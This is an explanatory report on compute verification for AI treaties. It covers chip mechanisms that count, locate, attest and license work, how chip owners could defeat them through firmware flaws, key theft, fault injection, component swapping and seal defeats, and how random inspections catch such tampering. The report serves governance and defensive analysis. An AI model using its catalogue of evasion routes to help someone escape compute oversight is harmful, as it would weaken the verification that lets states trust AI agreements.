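# Tamper resistance of AI chips and the incentives to subvert compute verification

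## What compute verification asks of a chip, and who might tamper with it

Compute verification means checking that AI chips do only what their owner has declared, or only what an agreement allows. AI chips, or accelerators, are processors built for the arithmetic of neural networks, such as Nvidia's H100. Developers link thousands of them into a cluster to carry out a training run, a single computation, often lasting months, that turns a large body of data into a working model. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives more than 100,000 H100s as an example of the scale at the frontier. Functions on the chips, called hardware-enabled mechanisms, could do part of the checking by reporting on the chips' use or restricting it. However, the party being inspected holds the chips and can take them apart.

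Suppose two rival states, such as the United States and China, agree to train no model with more than a fixed amount of computation. Neither can tell from outside a building what the chips inside are computing, so each has to rely at least partly on reports from chips that the other side's engineers install, power and repair. This agreement is hypothetical, but the two governments have begun to talk about AI. In September 2026 they were reported to have agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). In November the two presidents agreed that AI should not launch major military strikes on its own, though neither side has explained how that will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) argues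 that verification could widen the scope for cooperation by making each country more confident that the other was keeping its word.

Compute verification checks chips rather than data or algorithms, which anyone can copy, because chips are physical objects and large collections of them need conspicuous buildings and a great deal of power. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* adds that computation is measurable and that a single company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

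Proposals for AI treaties differ in how much they rely on the chips themselves. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight of them: seven include on-site inspectors, four include verification functions on the chip, four include kill switches, and three include licences in the chip's firmware, its low-level software. These measures apply to chips that the inspecting side already knows about. Finding hidden chips and tracking new ones as they leave the factory are separate tasks.

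In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) borrow two terms from computer security for the parties. The prover is the company or government whose chips are being checked, and it tries to show that it complies, whether or not it does. The verifier is the other government or third party that does the checking. In the US-China case, each state plays both roles. In the threat model of *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), the prover controls the machine's workload, number formats, clock speeds and idle states, while the verifier has only the readings from one power meter that it trusts.

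### The four functions

A chip may first have to count its work. A meter records clock cycles, arithmetic operations, memory traffic or energy, and the chip signs the total with a private cryptographic key. The verifier checks the signature against the matching public key to learn which chip the number came from. A signed statement by a device about its identity, state or activity is called an attestation. The signature protects the number only after signing, so if the owner has altered the meter, the chip will put a valid signature on a false count. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that the H100 already has counters for operations, memory accesses and power, but they were designed for debugging and firmware can access them. Ansari considers them the weakest option against a determined owner.

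To work out the total compute used for each model from the totals for each chip, a verifier also needs to know which chips worked together. Ansari cites a calculation by the research organisation RAND in which a developer splits the training of the language model BLOOM, about 5.8 × 10²³ operations, into 58 jobs of 10²² operations, each small enough to escape notice.

The second function is to prove the chip's identity and location. Each chip holds its own key, and servers at known places send it a message and time the signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply within two milliseconds means the chip is no more than 300 kilometres away. The owner can delay the reply, but O'Gara and colleagues observe that the verifier can treat an unexplained delay as a bad sign. Copying the key is a much more serious threat, because an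 owner who can read it out of one chip can load it into another, which then answers from the approved building while the first works somewhere else.

Third, the chip may sign a record of its workload, such as a certificate that a given model came from given code and data. But a prover could produce accurate certificates for its permitted work and none for the rest. To prevent this, Baker and colleagues would rely on secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved system software. If that software always writes the certificate, the owner cannot secretly leave one out. The record also need not expose the model. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes claims of the form "less than X operations" that the verifier can check without learning the exact figure.

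The fourth function is refusal. The chip stops or slows down when its licence runs out. Intel already sells some processor features by licence. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each checking for authorisation separately, so that an attacker has no single part to defeat.

Petrie and colleagues would combine all four functions in a guarantee processor, a separate, publicly auditable processor that sits between the AI chip and the outside world and shares a secure enclosure with the chip. Experts disagree widely about how soon anyone could build such mechanisms to the standard a treaty between rivals would require. The UN Scientific Advisory Board found estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". Ansari rates location checks in software as a near-term prospect but finds that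 metering on the chip and hardware off-switches still need research.

### The owner as attacker

Most chip security is meant to protect the chip's owner. O'Gara and colleagues list its traditional aims as keeping users' data private and stopping outsiders from stealing secrets or taking over the machine. In compute verification the user is the possible attacker, but the features that seem suitable for it were designed to protect the user. Confidential computing, which shields a customer's code and data from the cloud company that runs the machine, is the obvious candidate for producing signed workload records. Yet its designers generally leave sophisticated physical attacks out of scope, as Ansari notes, and RAND found that the H100's version does not protect the operation of the chip itself from physical attack.

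There are precedents for guarding a device against the person who holds it. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report by Onni Aarne and colleagues for the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), mentions the iPhone, which blocks unauthorised apps, and the hardware that some multiplayer games use against cheats. The iPhone case is mildly encouraging. According to Baker and colleagues, owners commonly broke its protection in the early to mid 2010s, but publicly known methods now work only on phones whose software is several years out of date. However, a state might gain a military or economic lead by evading a training limit, which is far more than an owner gains by breaking a phone's protection.

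The owner of a data centre is also far better placed to tamper with chips than a thief or a hacker. It decides who enters the building and can cut the power, which disables any sensor without a battery. It can buy the microscopes and ion beams that chip makers use to find faults in their products. An owner of 100,000 chips can also ruin many of them while looking for a method that works. Methods range from altering firmware to working directly on the circuits, and O'Gara and colleagues note that the equipment for some of them is getting cheaper.

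### Degrees of protection

Writers on the subject use "tamper-proof" and its relatives loosely. O'Gara and colleagues define them as follows:

- *Anti-tamper* covers any measure that makes physical tampering harder.
- *Tamper-evident* measures do not prevent an attack, but an inspector can quickly and cheaply see that one has happened.
- *Tamper-resistant* measures push the cost of an attack beyond the budgets of some attackers, though not of all the relevant ones.
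- *Tamper-responding* measures (they write "tamper-respondent") react to an attack, for example by deleting keys when someone opens the enclosure.
- *Tamper-proof* measures put tampering beyond the ability and budget of every relevant attacker.

A device can fit several of these categories at once. An enclosure that wipes its keys is tamper-responding, and it is also tamper-evident if the owner cannot restore the keys.

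Whether a chip's enclosure is tamper-proof depends on who might attack it. The same enclosure might be tamper-proof against a start-up that wants to avoid a reporting rule but only tamper-resistant against a state with its own chip laboratories. Nobody has shown that any AI chip is tamper-proof against states. Petrie and colleagues call their enclosure tamper-proof, but that is a design goal, and they concede that early versions may have to compromise on security.

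### Who is cheating, and how openly

CNAS distinguishes three settings by how much attackers will spend and how much they mind being discovered. In a minimally adversarial setting, attackers spend little and are very averse to discovery. An example is a cloud company that wants to avoid a reporting rule but could face fines and lose customers if exposed. In a covertly adversarial setting, attackers will spend substantial sums but still want secrecy. A treaty party might train a forbidden model in a declared data centre and report no violation, and it needs secrecy because its advantage lasts only while the other side keeps holding back. In an openly adversarial setting, attackers spend very large sums and do not care who knows, such as a state that has left the treaty, expelled the inspectors and kept the chips.

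Ansari sorts attackers by their resources instead. Commercial firms mostly look for weaknesses in software and licence checks, well-funded non-state groups can carry out selective physical attacks with commercially available equipment, and states have semiconductor laboratories and may be able to corrupt the supply chain. An attacker's place in one scheme doesn't determine its place in the other, since a terrorist group may have little money and no fear of exposure, while a state may have almost unlimited money and a great deal to lose from being caught.

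This matters for Ansari's main recommendation that chip security against states should aim for evidence of tampering, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does, rather than absolute tamper-proofing. That standard seems right for a state that is cheating in secret, but if a state has openly left the agreement, its rivals learn nothing new from a broken seal.

A state can also move from one setting to another while it owns the same chips. Makers can rarely repair hardware flaws after manufacture, so a designer has to guess the worst setting a chip will face in its working life. That life is fairly short (O'Gara and colleagues assume about three years), which limits how much a departing state can do with the chips it keeps.

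### Evidence of tampering, or a chip that stops

Baker and colleagues distinguish verification, which detects breaches, from enforcement, which penalises or stops them. Nuclear inspection is divided the same way, with the IAEA checking for breaches and referring apparent ones to states, mainly through the UN Security Council. Counting, location checks and signed records all serve verification. Blocking unlicensed work is enforcement, though it also gives the verifier some assurance.

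For a chip that only reports information, evidence of tampering may be enough. Suppose a prover alters the meters on several thousand chips so that the reported totals look normal. An inspector who examines a random sample finds the damage, and the verifier then distrusts everything from that site. Baker and colleagues therefore call for secure boot to be at least tamper-evident and backed by random inspections, and CNAS takes the same view wherever occasional inspections are possible. Inspectors must get access soon enough for their findings to matter. Verifying location is harder because when a chip is moved off site, the evidence of tampering is no longer there to inspect. The verifier would need a register of chips and the right to demand to inspect any particular one.

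What Baker and colleagues call compliance-locked chips would refuse forbidden work, so they would be useless for a violation even in a data centre that the verifier never found. A seal that reveals tampering does not help where nobody inspects, so these chips have to be tamper-proof, or at least disable themselves when someone attacks them. Petrie and colleagues want enforcement for exactly the actors that punishment does not deter, such as terrorist groups that are indifferent to it and powerful states that can resist it. Enforcement therefore needs the strongest protection and has to withstand open attack, in some cases by the richest attackers.

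Licensing also raises a political problem, because whoever issues the licences can switch off another country's chips. Ansari expects many states to find that unacceptable. Petrie and colleagues suggest giving control of the rules to a quorum of states. Baker and colleagues outline a milder arrangement, in which a small, known set of the prover's own chips approves the licences while the verifier monitors all communication with them. The verifier sees every approval but cannot veto any, so the prover keeps control of its chips.

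If neither kind of protection convinces the other side, states could turn to two cruder measures described in *The Closing Window* (2026). They could open all their workloads to each other, or switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm it. Koopmanschap and Barten regard complete shutdown as dependable because an operator can cut the power to a whole facility from a single point, but it also ends the income from running existing models. States could end up resorting to these measures without any successful attack, because a strong enough suspicion that the chips can be subverted would undermine the agreement just as much.

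## How physical tampering can defeat compute tracking

A usage report depends on several parts of a machine. A meter near the arithmetic units counts operations, memory keeps the total when the power is off, and a clock timestamps it. A security processor then signs the report with the chip's private key, and a network connection sends it to the verifier. The owner can falsify the report by defeating any one of these parts, so the system is only as secure as the weakest of them.

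### From the meter to the network

If someone alters a meter, its false count still gets a valid signature. O'Gara and colleagues point out that users can directly control and reset the counters on today's AI chips, so falsifying them takes only software access. A purpose-built secure meter would remove this control, so the owner would have to tamper with the circuit itself or the wiring that carries its readings.

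The running total has to survive a restart, so designers would keep it in a monotonic counter, a memory whose value can only increase. Tampering would lower the total, making the chip appear to have done less work or to have more of its licence left. Flash memory is too slow to record every operation, and it wears out with frequent writing. O'Gara and colleagues therefore suggest saving the total at intervals, such as once an hour, with a capacitor that stores enough energy for a last save when the power fails. Without the capacitor, the chip's owner could erase up to an hour of counted work by cutting the power.

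A slow clock would extend any licence that expires on a fixed date. It would also distort reports in chip-hours. Running the chip above its rated speed would distort these reports too, and Baker and colleagues say the system would have to detect or counter it. The owner may not need to open the chip to try slowing its clock, since temperature and power supply can both affect the clock's rate. One defence is sensors that delete the chip's keys when they record abnormal conditions.

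Stealing the private key achieves more than any of these. An owner who has it can sign any report they like without altering the meter or clock. Extracting the key requires possession of the chip and either a laboratory that can probe its circuits or instruments that measure its power use and electromagnetic emissions, from which the key can be inferred. Ansari judges that commercially available equipment is enough for the second method against small signing circuits.

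A stolen key can also be misused far from the chip that held it. *TEE Anchor* (2026) considers an attacker who extracts a key from its own machine and uses it to pass off that machine's work as a trusted organisation's. The verifier sees a valid signature from a genuine processor but can't tell who owns it. The paper proposes that organisations endorse their own machines. In a treaty, a register that ties each key to a particular chip and site would serve the same purpose, but it would not help if the prover stole the key from one of its own registered chips.

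The security processor may also check licences. In the scheme that O'Gara and colleagues describe, it checks the issuer's signature, compares the device number on the licence with its own, and rejects any licence with an old serial number. These checks stop forged, transferred and reused licences, but only if nobody can alter the memory that holds the issuer's public key, the device number and the last serial number. An attacker could tamper with that memory, make the processor skip the check, or disable the circuit that slows the chip down. Making the processor skip the check may require only physical possession of the chip and electrical equipment, not a chip laboratory.

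Tampering could also defeat limits on how many chips can work together, and the owner may need to alter very few devices to do it. Some agreements might set such limits, which chips would enforce by checking each other's identities before exchanging data. In one common training method, groups of chips work on different data and then share averaged results. O'Gara and colleagues warn that a small number of altered devices could pass those averages between clusters that are supposed to be separate. If the limit is 50,000 chips and the owner has two clusters of that size, joining them might take tampering with a few devices, while falsifying the meters would take tampering with up to 100,000. Training methods that communicate less make the hidden link easier. Ansari cites INTELLECT-1, a model trained on machines that synchronised only once every 38 minutes.

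Baker and colleagues describe a related problem in clusters that mix compliant chips with altered ones. The altered chips can exchange data without recording it, or an altered general-purpose processor can send unrecorded instructions to an unaltered AI chip. They propose that each compliant chip require a certificate, signed by the verifier, from every other chip in the cluster. The chips would then encrypt the connection or repeat the check periodically, in case the owner swaps out a chip after the first check.

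### Which attacks spread

The classes of attack differ in whether one success carries over to other chips and in what an inspector could find afterwards.

| Attack class | What it could achieve | Access needed | Does one success spread? | Likely traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw in firmware or licence logic | False counts, skipped licence checks | Software control of the machine | Yes, to every chip with the flaw, until a repair | None on the hardware; a signed record of the firmware may show a change |
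| Theft of the maker's or licence issuer's signing key | Altered firmware or forged licences that chips accept | The maker's or issuer's systems | Yes, to every chip that trusts the key | None on the chips |
| Theft of one chip's key | False reports, a copied identity | Possession of the chip and measuring or laboratory equipment | Partly: unlimited reports, but under one identity | Few if inferred from emissions; damage if probed; possibly duplicates in a register |
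| Induced error during a security check | A skipped check | Possession of the running machine and electrical equipment | No, but the method and equipment are reusable | Possibly none on the chip |
| Device inserted between components | Data read or altered on its way | An open server | No | Visible while in place |
| Separation and recombination of components | An AI chip without its monitor | A workshop that can remove and remount parts | No, but it suits an assembly line | Mismatched identifiers, marks on the board |
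| Circuit editing | A permanent change to a meter or lock | A chip-analysis laboratory | No | Physical changes that another laboratory can find |

Ansari considers it economically implausible for even a state to edit or probe thousands of chips one at a time, and sees a more serious threat in a flaw planted in the supply chain, which would affect a whole production run. Rough arithmetic supports the first point. Ten laboratories each editing one chip a day would finish about 11,000 in three years, the working life that O'Gara and colleagues assume. That is roughly a tenth of a 100,000-chip cluster, and many of the edited chips would be nearly obsolete by the time they were ready.

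This is less reassuring where a few altered chips are enough, as with the hidden link between clusters. Electron microscope images of a dismantled chip can also reveal a weakness that attackers can then exploit in every chip of the same design. O'Gara and colleagues suggest varying the design, for example by putting key sections into reconfigurable circuits, so that a successful attack works on only a fraction of chips. Replacing chips regularly also helps, provided the maker fixes known flaws in the next generation.

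The attacks that spread to the most chips also leave no physical mark on the hardware. A state that wants to cheat in secret would therefore prefer a firmware flaw or a stolen signing key to circuit editing, and an inspector who opened its servers might find nothing wrong. The verifier would have to rely on firmware attestation, prompt repairs and the power to revoke stolen keys. But malicious firmware may hide its own changes during attestation, because it reports on itself. Baker and colleagues say inspectors may need to dismantle some chips and scan the memory that stores the firmware.

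### Taking components apart and recombining them

The owner may be able to remove the part that does the monitoring while leaving every security circuit intact. An AI accelerator is assembled from separable pieces, mainly computing chips, memory chips and the interposer, a base layer that connects them. An attacker who cannot break into any single piece may still be able to take the accelerator apart and rebuild it in a form the designers did not intend.

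Dismantling and rebuilding graphics cards can be routine industrial work, even though each card needs separate handling. O'Gara and colleagues cite reports from November 2023 of factory assembly lines converting consumer cards for use in AI data centres, though those factories were not trying to defeat a treaty monitor.

The usual defense is component pairing. Each component compares identifiers with the others at startup and does not run in an unapproved combination, so a computing chip moved to a new board without its monitor would be useless. The identifiers must be hard to copy, so a plain serial number would probably not be enough. Each component would need a secret to answer a challenge, and that secret would need the same protection as the chip's signing key.

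Pairing also has to allow repairs. Parts fail regularly in a large cluster, and a ban on new combinations would force the owner to throw away working parts along with broken ones. If the rule allows replacements, someone has to authorise them, and the authority's signing key becomes another target for attackers. O'Gara and colleagues list secure replacement of broken hardware among their open questions.

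A monitor on the same piece of silicon as the AI processor is much harder to remove than a separate one. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) notes that signals inside a chip are harder to alter than signals on a board, and that an attacker can more easily separate a retrofitted monitor from its processor. A retrofitted monitor is safer on the main route for data, such as the network interface, than on a side connection, where an attacker could more easily feed it false readings.

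The disadvantage of building the monitor into the chip is that it takes longer. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with integrated monitors would displace older ones in frontier AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after the manufacturer starts work. An agreement reached before then would have to rely on monitors that are easier to detach, probably inside an enclosure that protects both the monitor and the chip.

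### Smaller features and more layers

Advances in chip manufacturing make targeted tampering harder, although they also help attackers in another respect. Circuit features are shrinking, more metal layers connect them, and advanced packaging places several chips side by side or stacked in one unit. An attacker who wants to change a particular meter or lock must therefore find a tiny target in a crowded structure, perhaps under other layers, and alter it without breaking anything nearby.

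An inspector who suspects a change has to search the same structure. O'Gara and colleagues make this point about Trojans, which are malicious circuits hidden in a chip, but it should also apply to later edits. To check a chip thoroughly, a laboratory removes its layers one by one and images each with an electron microscope, which destroys the chip. Baker and colleagues cite up to 100 layers for modern chips. The inspector also needs a trustworthy copy of the original design to compare with the images, and chip makers guard their designs closely.

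The inspector's task is in some ways harder than the attacker's, because the attacker needs to find only one useful place to tamper, while the inspector may have to rule out changes everywhere on the chip. Baker and colleagues suggest reducing the work by scanning only certain components, such as a known security module, and by dismantling several chips at once to reach different layers in each. This is a good reason to keep the security functions in one small, separate block. The inspector would still have to confirm that the block isn't a decoy and that the rest of the chip uses it.

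A chip's complexity does little to stop an attacker who finds a firmware flaw or obtains a signing key, since neither requires locating a particular transistor. Complexity may also become a weaker obstacle to physical attacks as the tools for imaging and editing chips get cheaper.

### The record of secure boot and other chip security

Baker and colleagues doubt that the security features of current and next-generation AI chips are robust enough for verifying an agreement between rivals. They cite leading companies' mixed record on security. Researchers with small budgets have repeatedly defeated these companies' security features, and in 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke Intel's Trusted Platform Module, a component for storing cryptographic keys, despite its high security certification. Apple, Nvidia and SpaceX have all had failures in secure boot.

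By Intel's count, people found 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's confidential computing and root-of-trust technology, the hardware on which a machine's other security checks depend. Intel also reported 21 hardware vulnerabilities that year, all of which it found internally. Neither figure measures how easily an owner could falsify a usage report. A company that searches harder will find more flaws, and the totals do not show how many would help someone with physical access to the machine.

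Baker and colleagues treat the second figure as a sign that outsiders do too little testing, although Intel has worked with outside reviewers. Academic hardware specialists told them that companies rarely ask leading security laboratories to attack their products. Rewards for reporting even critical hardware flaws seldom exceeded $100,000, and Nvidia had no reward programme when Baker and colleagues wrote in 2025. Newer defences also lack testing. MITRE (2026), a US research organisation, published a draft threat model for continuous remote attestation but left tests of its proposed defences to future work.

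Commercial incentives also discourage strong security, because security checks can slow a chip down or delay its release, and customers buy AI chips mainly for their speed. One specialist told Baker and colleagues that it was "very difficult" to persuade hardware companies to give up performance for security. The specialists often recommended a dedicated security module, which is easier to protect because it does little else, but Nvidia's chips use a processor with broader duties. However, Petrie and Aarne report that the security logic on the chips' internal controllers appears to have undergone formal verification, a mathematical check that a design meets its specification.

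Permanent flaws are the hardest weaknesses to deal with. Makers can often update firmware, but not the part in boot ROM, a read-only memory that holds the first instructions a chip runs. If a serious flaw is there or in the circuits, the only complete remedy is a new chip. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Few governments would pay that much quickly, so a verifier who learned of such a flaw during an agreement would probably have to rely on inspections and outside sensors instead.

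The decline in successful attacks on iPhones suggests that device security can improve. But that improvement depends partly on people installing updates, and the owner of an AI chip may prefer to keep flawed firmware. Rollback protection, which Petrie and Aarne describe, makes a chip refuse firmware older than a version number stored in its secure memory. This stops the owner from returning to an old version but does not force them to install a new one. The verifier would have to require a signed statement of the chip's current firmware version and treat a missing statement as a breach.

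### Why confidential computing trusts the host

Confidential computing does not defend against sophisticated physical attacks because its designers trust whoever houses the machine not to attempt them. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's version, describes a customer who does not trust the cloud company's hypervisor, the software that divides a server among customers, but does trust the company not to attack the chip. This trust is reasonable for ordinary cloud customers. Confidential computing still protects them against prying administrators and compromised software, and a physical attack requires special equipment and possession of the running machine.

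Chip designers exclude some physical attacks from the threats they defend against, but not all. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) explains that encrypted memory protects against someone who removes the memory chips and examines them elsewhere. The designers exclude active interference with a running machine. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) lists microscope probing and deliberately induced faults among the attacks that both AMD and Intel exclude. Schemes designed specifically for AI often have the same limit. *PAL*M* (2026), a method for attesting properties of large models on Intel processors and Nvidia H100s, puts physical attacks out of scope, including swapping one AI chip for another.

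In compute verification, the host is the party that must prove its compliance, so a verifier cannot assume that the host won't physically attack the hardware. In October 2025 SecurityWeek reported that researchers had used a physical attack to defeat the current attestation of Intel and AMD processors, along with Nvidia's AI-chip attestation, which depends on those processors. Intel (2025) replied that it still considered such attacks out of scope, and AMD took the same view. *AMD SEV-SNP* also argues that such results "confirm rather than refute" the decision to exclude physical attacks. That exclusion is reasonable for a product sold to cloud customers, but a treaty verifier would need protection against physical attacks, which the makers do not promise.

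*Proof of Cloud* points out that an attestation report contains no evidence that the building prevents the attacks the chip was not designed to resist. It proposes that the data centre protect the server's casing and vouch for the machine with a certificate. In a treaty, the prover runs the data centre, so the certificate would be useful only if the verifier had its own grounds for trusting the building, such as seals, cameras or inspections.

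Confidential computing may still be worth using. French cybersecurity agency ANSSI's *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) finds that it adds a useful layer of defence, despite its vulnerabilities and lack of security certifications. Petrie and Aarne think software records backed by confidential computing may be secure enough for domestic regulation, where a company would struggle to hide a major effort to break it. Between states, they would use such records while better hardware is in development, and would add tamper evidence, intelligence work and separate sensors to check the chips' reports.

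## Tamper-evident seals and inspection of random samples

A verifier can mark equipment in a building it does not trust and return later to check the marks. The simplest mark is a seal. Johnston (2006) stresses in *Tamper-Indicating Seals* that a seal, unlike a lock, is not meant to keep anyone out. Most seals break easily because an unbreakable one would not record a break-in. A seal works if the equipment's owner can neither repair it after breaking it nor replace it with a copy.

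### How a seal works as evidence

Every seal needs a unique feature that is hard to copy. Johnston and Garcia explain in *Analyzing Vulnerability Results for Tags and Tamper-Indicating Seals* that without one, an intruder could remove the seal and fit a duplicate. The inspector records the feature at installation and checks the seal against that record on the next visit.

Wagman's *Small device, big effect* describes the tamper-evident metal seal that the IAEA has used since the 1960s. It is a small copper and brass cap, with unique markings on its inner surfaces, that snaps shut over the ends of a wire looped around the item. To check it, an inspector cuts the wire and takes both the wire and the seal back to headquarters in Vienna. A newer version has a pattern etched into its surface and can be checked on the spot. The inspector takes three reference photographs when fitting it and compares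 them with new ones on a later visit. On-the-spot checks would be useful in a data centre, where a forbidden training run could continue while a seal was on its way to a laboratory.

A wire seal protects only the opening it closes, so an intruder may go in through another panel. One solution is to give the whole enclosure a fingerprint. *Puck Passive Loop Seal* (White, Parada and colleagues, 2024) describes a small-scale prototype built at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States. Its transparent body, about three centimetres across, holds fragments of coloured beads whose random arrangement identifies it. The beads contain a chemical that turns black in air, so drilling into the body anywhere leaves a visible mark. Other enclosures use a physical unclonable function (PUF), which derives a secret key from electrical measurements of random variations in the enclosure.

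Seals can show that someone opened a case, but not what they did next or whether the chip has left the building in its sealed case. Cameras can provide some of this information. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras, mainly to ensure that declared chips stay where they are. Scher and Thiergart think states could start immediately, given access to the sites. Baker and colleagues add that the cameras should be tamper-evident and that inspectors should check them on site. The IAEA already seals its surveillance cameras. However, cameras cannot detect firmware changes, and they might record things the owner has good reason to hide.

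Repairs complicate the sealing of any data centre, because each one may require breaking a seal and fitting a new one. If the owner's technicians do both, the new seal gives no evidence of what they did in between. *Developing reliable safeguards seals for application verification and removal by State operators* describes the same problem at a planned Swedish repository for nuclear waste, where casks would need sealing and unsealing about once a day for decades. The IAEA lets operators apply seals or remove them, but not both, so at least one site would need inspectors continuously. A data centre could reduce the number of inspector visits by collecting broken servers in a room monitored by camera and having an inspector reseal them in batches.

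### The Los Alamos tests

Much of the public evidence on how well seals work comes from a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, that spent more than a decade defeating them. The team defines defeating a seal as opening it and then resealing or replacing it without the usual inspection detecting it. The first study, *Vulnerability assessment of passive tamper-indicating seals* (Johnston, Garcia and Grace, 1995), covered 79 designs, some in use or under consideration for nuclear security. The team defeated all 79 with quick, low-tech methods.

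Johnston and Garcia, in *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices*, extended earlier work to 94 seal designs and demonstrated 132 defeats. A practised person working alone needed 4.3 minutes on average. The fastest defeat took three seconds and the slowest about two hours. Tools and materials cost $56 on average and never more than $750. Expensive seals were hardly any better, since each extra dollar added less than a second to the time needed.

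The seals did no better as the sample grew. By 2006 the team had studied 244 designs closely, including 46 in use for nuclear safeguards, and Johnston reported an average defeat time of 1.4 minutes and a median of 43 seconds. The first attack on a design cost $78 on average, and each later one cost 62 cents. At those averages, one person could defeat the seals on 1,000 servers in about 23 hours for roughly $700. Electronic seals did no better than cheap mechanical ones, partly because inspectors trusted the electronic reader even when the seal was visibly damaged.

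These figures are old and predate the IAEA's newer seal. They describe seals alone, whereas a real facility also has guards and cameras. But the attackers used ordinary tools, and a state could do much more.

Johnston found simple, cheap countermeasures for about 60% of the attacks and more complicated ones for another 30%. Most of these countermeasures changed how people used the seals rather than the seals themselves. For example, few inspectors had a genuine seal to compare with the one they were checking, and companies threw away used seals that a counterfeiter could use for parts. Training inspectors to look for the most likely attacks also helped. However, Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco (2002) observed in *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices* that users almost never made such changes.

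Johnston proposed an "anti-evidence" seal, which starts with a secret showing that nobody has opened it and erases the secret at the first intrusion. An ordinary seal has to preserve a sign of tampering until the inspector arrives, which gives the intruder time to hide it. With an anti-evidence seal, the intruder would instead have to guess the erased secret, and a guess at a two-byte secret has a 1 in 65,536 chance of being right. The inspector has to report the secret to headquarters, which also proves that the inspector checked the seal. The parts for one prototype cost less than $8. An AI chip enclosure that wipes its keys when opened works on the same principle.

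### How many chips to inspect

No inspectorate could examine 100,000 chips closely, so it would examine a random sample. Suppose the prover has altered a share *f* of the chips, and an inspector who examines an altered chip recognises the alteration with probability *s*. A chip picked at random then exposes the tampering with probability *s f*, and fails to with probability 1 − *s f*. If the inspections are independent, the chance that all *n* of them fail is (1 − *s f*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance of catching the prover at least once is therefore about

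1 − (1 − *s f*)ⁿ

This is approximate because inspectors would not pick the same chip twice, but the error is negligible when the sample is a small fraction of the fleet.

Suppose a prover has altered 1% of the chips in a fleet of 100,000. If inspectors never overlook an altered chip, inspecting 300 random chips gives them a 95% chance of catching the prover. If they overlook half of the altered chips they inspect, that chance falls to 78%, and they need to inspect 598 chips to bring it back to 95%.

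| Altered chips in a fleet of 100,000 | Chance of recognising one (*s*) | Chance of detection with 300 inspections | Inspections needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 95% | 299 |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 78% | 598 |
| 100 | 1 | 26% | about 3,000 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 14% | about 6,000 |
| 10 | 1 | 3% | about 26,000 |

As a rule of thumb, 95% confidence takes about 3/(*s f*) inspections. The size of the fleet hardly matters if the altered share stays the same, so 300 inspections would be enough for a million chips with 1% altered. Sampling therefore takes few inspections to catch a prover who has to falsify the meters on thousands of chips, but it is nearly useless against one who needs only ten altered devices, for example to pass data secretly between two clusters. To catch that, the verifier would have to check every device on the connections between clusters rather than a sample of the whole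 fleet.

The formula also lets a verifier compare quick inspections with thorough ones, because the chance of detection depends roughly on *s* times *n*. Checking 3,000 seals, with a one-in-ten chance of spotting each defeated one, is about as effective as 300 perfect laboratory examinations. The seal checks would probably be far cheaper and would leave the chips intact.

Repeated rounds add up in the same way, provided that each draws a fresh sample. With *s* = 0.5 and 1% of chips altered, a second round of 300 raises the chance of detection from 78% to 95%, and a third raises it to 99%. Inspectors could also spread the work out. If they inspected 50 chips a month, they would have a 22% chance of catching the prover in the first month, 53% within three months and 95% within a year. But a forbidden training run that takes three months would have a 47% chance of finishing before anyone notices.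 More inspections early on would help more than a high total at the end of the year.

This all assumes that inspectors miss each altered chip independently. Suppose instead that *s* = 0.5 reflects an even chance that the prover has found a method the inspectors' instruments cannot detect. Then 300 inspections catch the prover only 48% of the time, and further rounds cannot raise that above 50%. The Los Alamos results suggest this is a real concern. Johnston and Garcia knew of no technique, even in a forensic laboratory, that would reveal about 15% of their 289 demonstrated defeats. Repeating the same kind of inspection would not reveal such an attack, so the verifier needs different kinds. Baker and colleagues suggest publishing some details of a verification system so that outsiders can test them, and keeping others secret so that a prover cannot prepare for everything.

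### How a prover could avoid the sample

The formula also assumes that inspectors can examine the chips they pick, but a prover could prevent this in several ways. The easiest may be to claim that a chip is lost, broken or away for repair. In the example above, a sample of 300 contains three altered chips on average, so the prover needs only about three excuses, which would look like ordinary wear and tear in a fleet of 100,000. The verifier should count a missing chip as a failed inspection and require the owner to keep broken chips until an inspector has seen them. Baker and colleagues propose tracking random samples of chips from the factory to their destruction, which would make it harder to falsely record chips as lost or destroyed.

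A prover who can predict which chips will be sampled can leave those chips untouched, or restore them before the inspectors arrive. People have defeated seals quickly, so a day's notice might be enough. The verifier should draw the sample only once inspectors are on site and cameras cover the hall, using a random method that neither side controls. Ansari cites a proposed scale of assurance for AI audits whose top level includes short-notice inspections and destructive tests of sample hardware. The scale's creators considered its highest levels not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

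The location of the altered chips doesn't affect the chance of detection if inspectors sample evenly across the whole fleet, but it does if they visit one building at a time, as they may prefer to. Suppose the 100,000 chips are in ten equal halls and the prover keeps all 1,000 altered ones in a single hall. Inspectors who pick one hall at random and examine 300 chips there will almost certainly find the tampering if they pick the right hall, but they have only a one in ten chance of picking it. Taking 30 chips from each hall brings the chance of detection back to 96% when *s* = 1.

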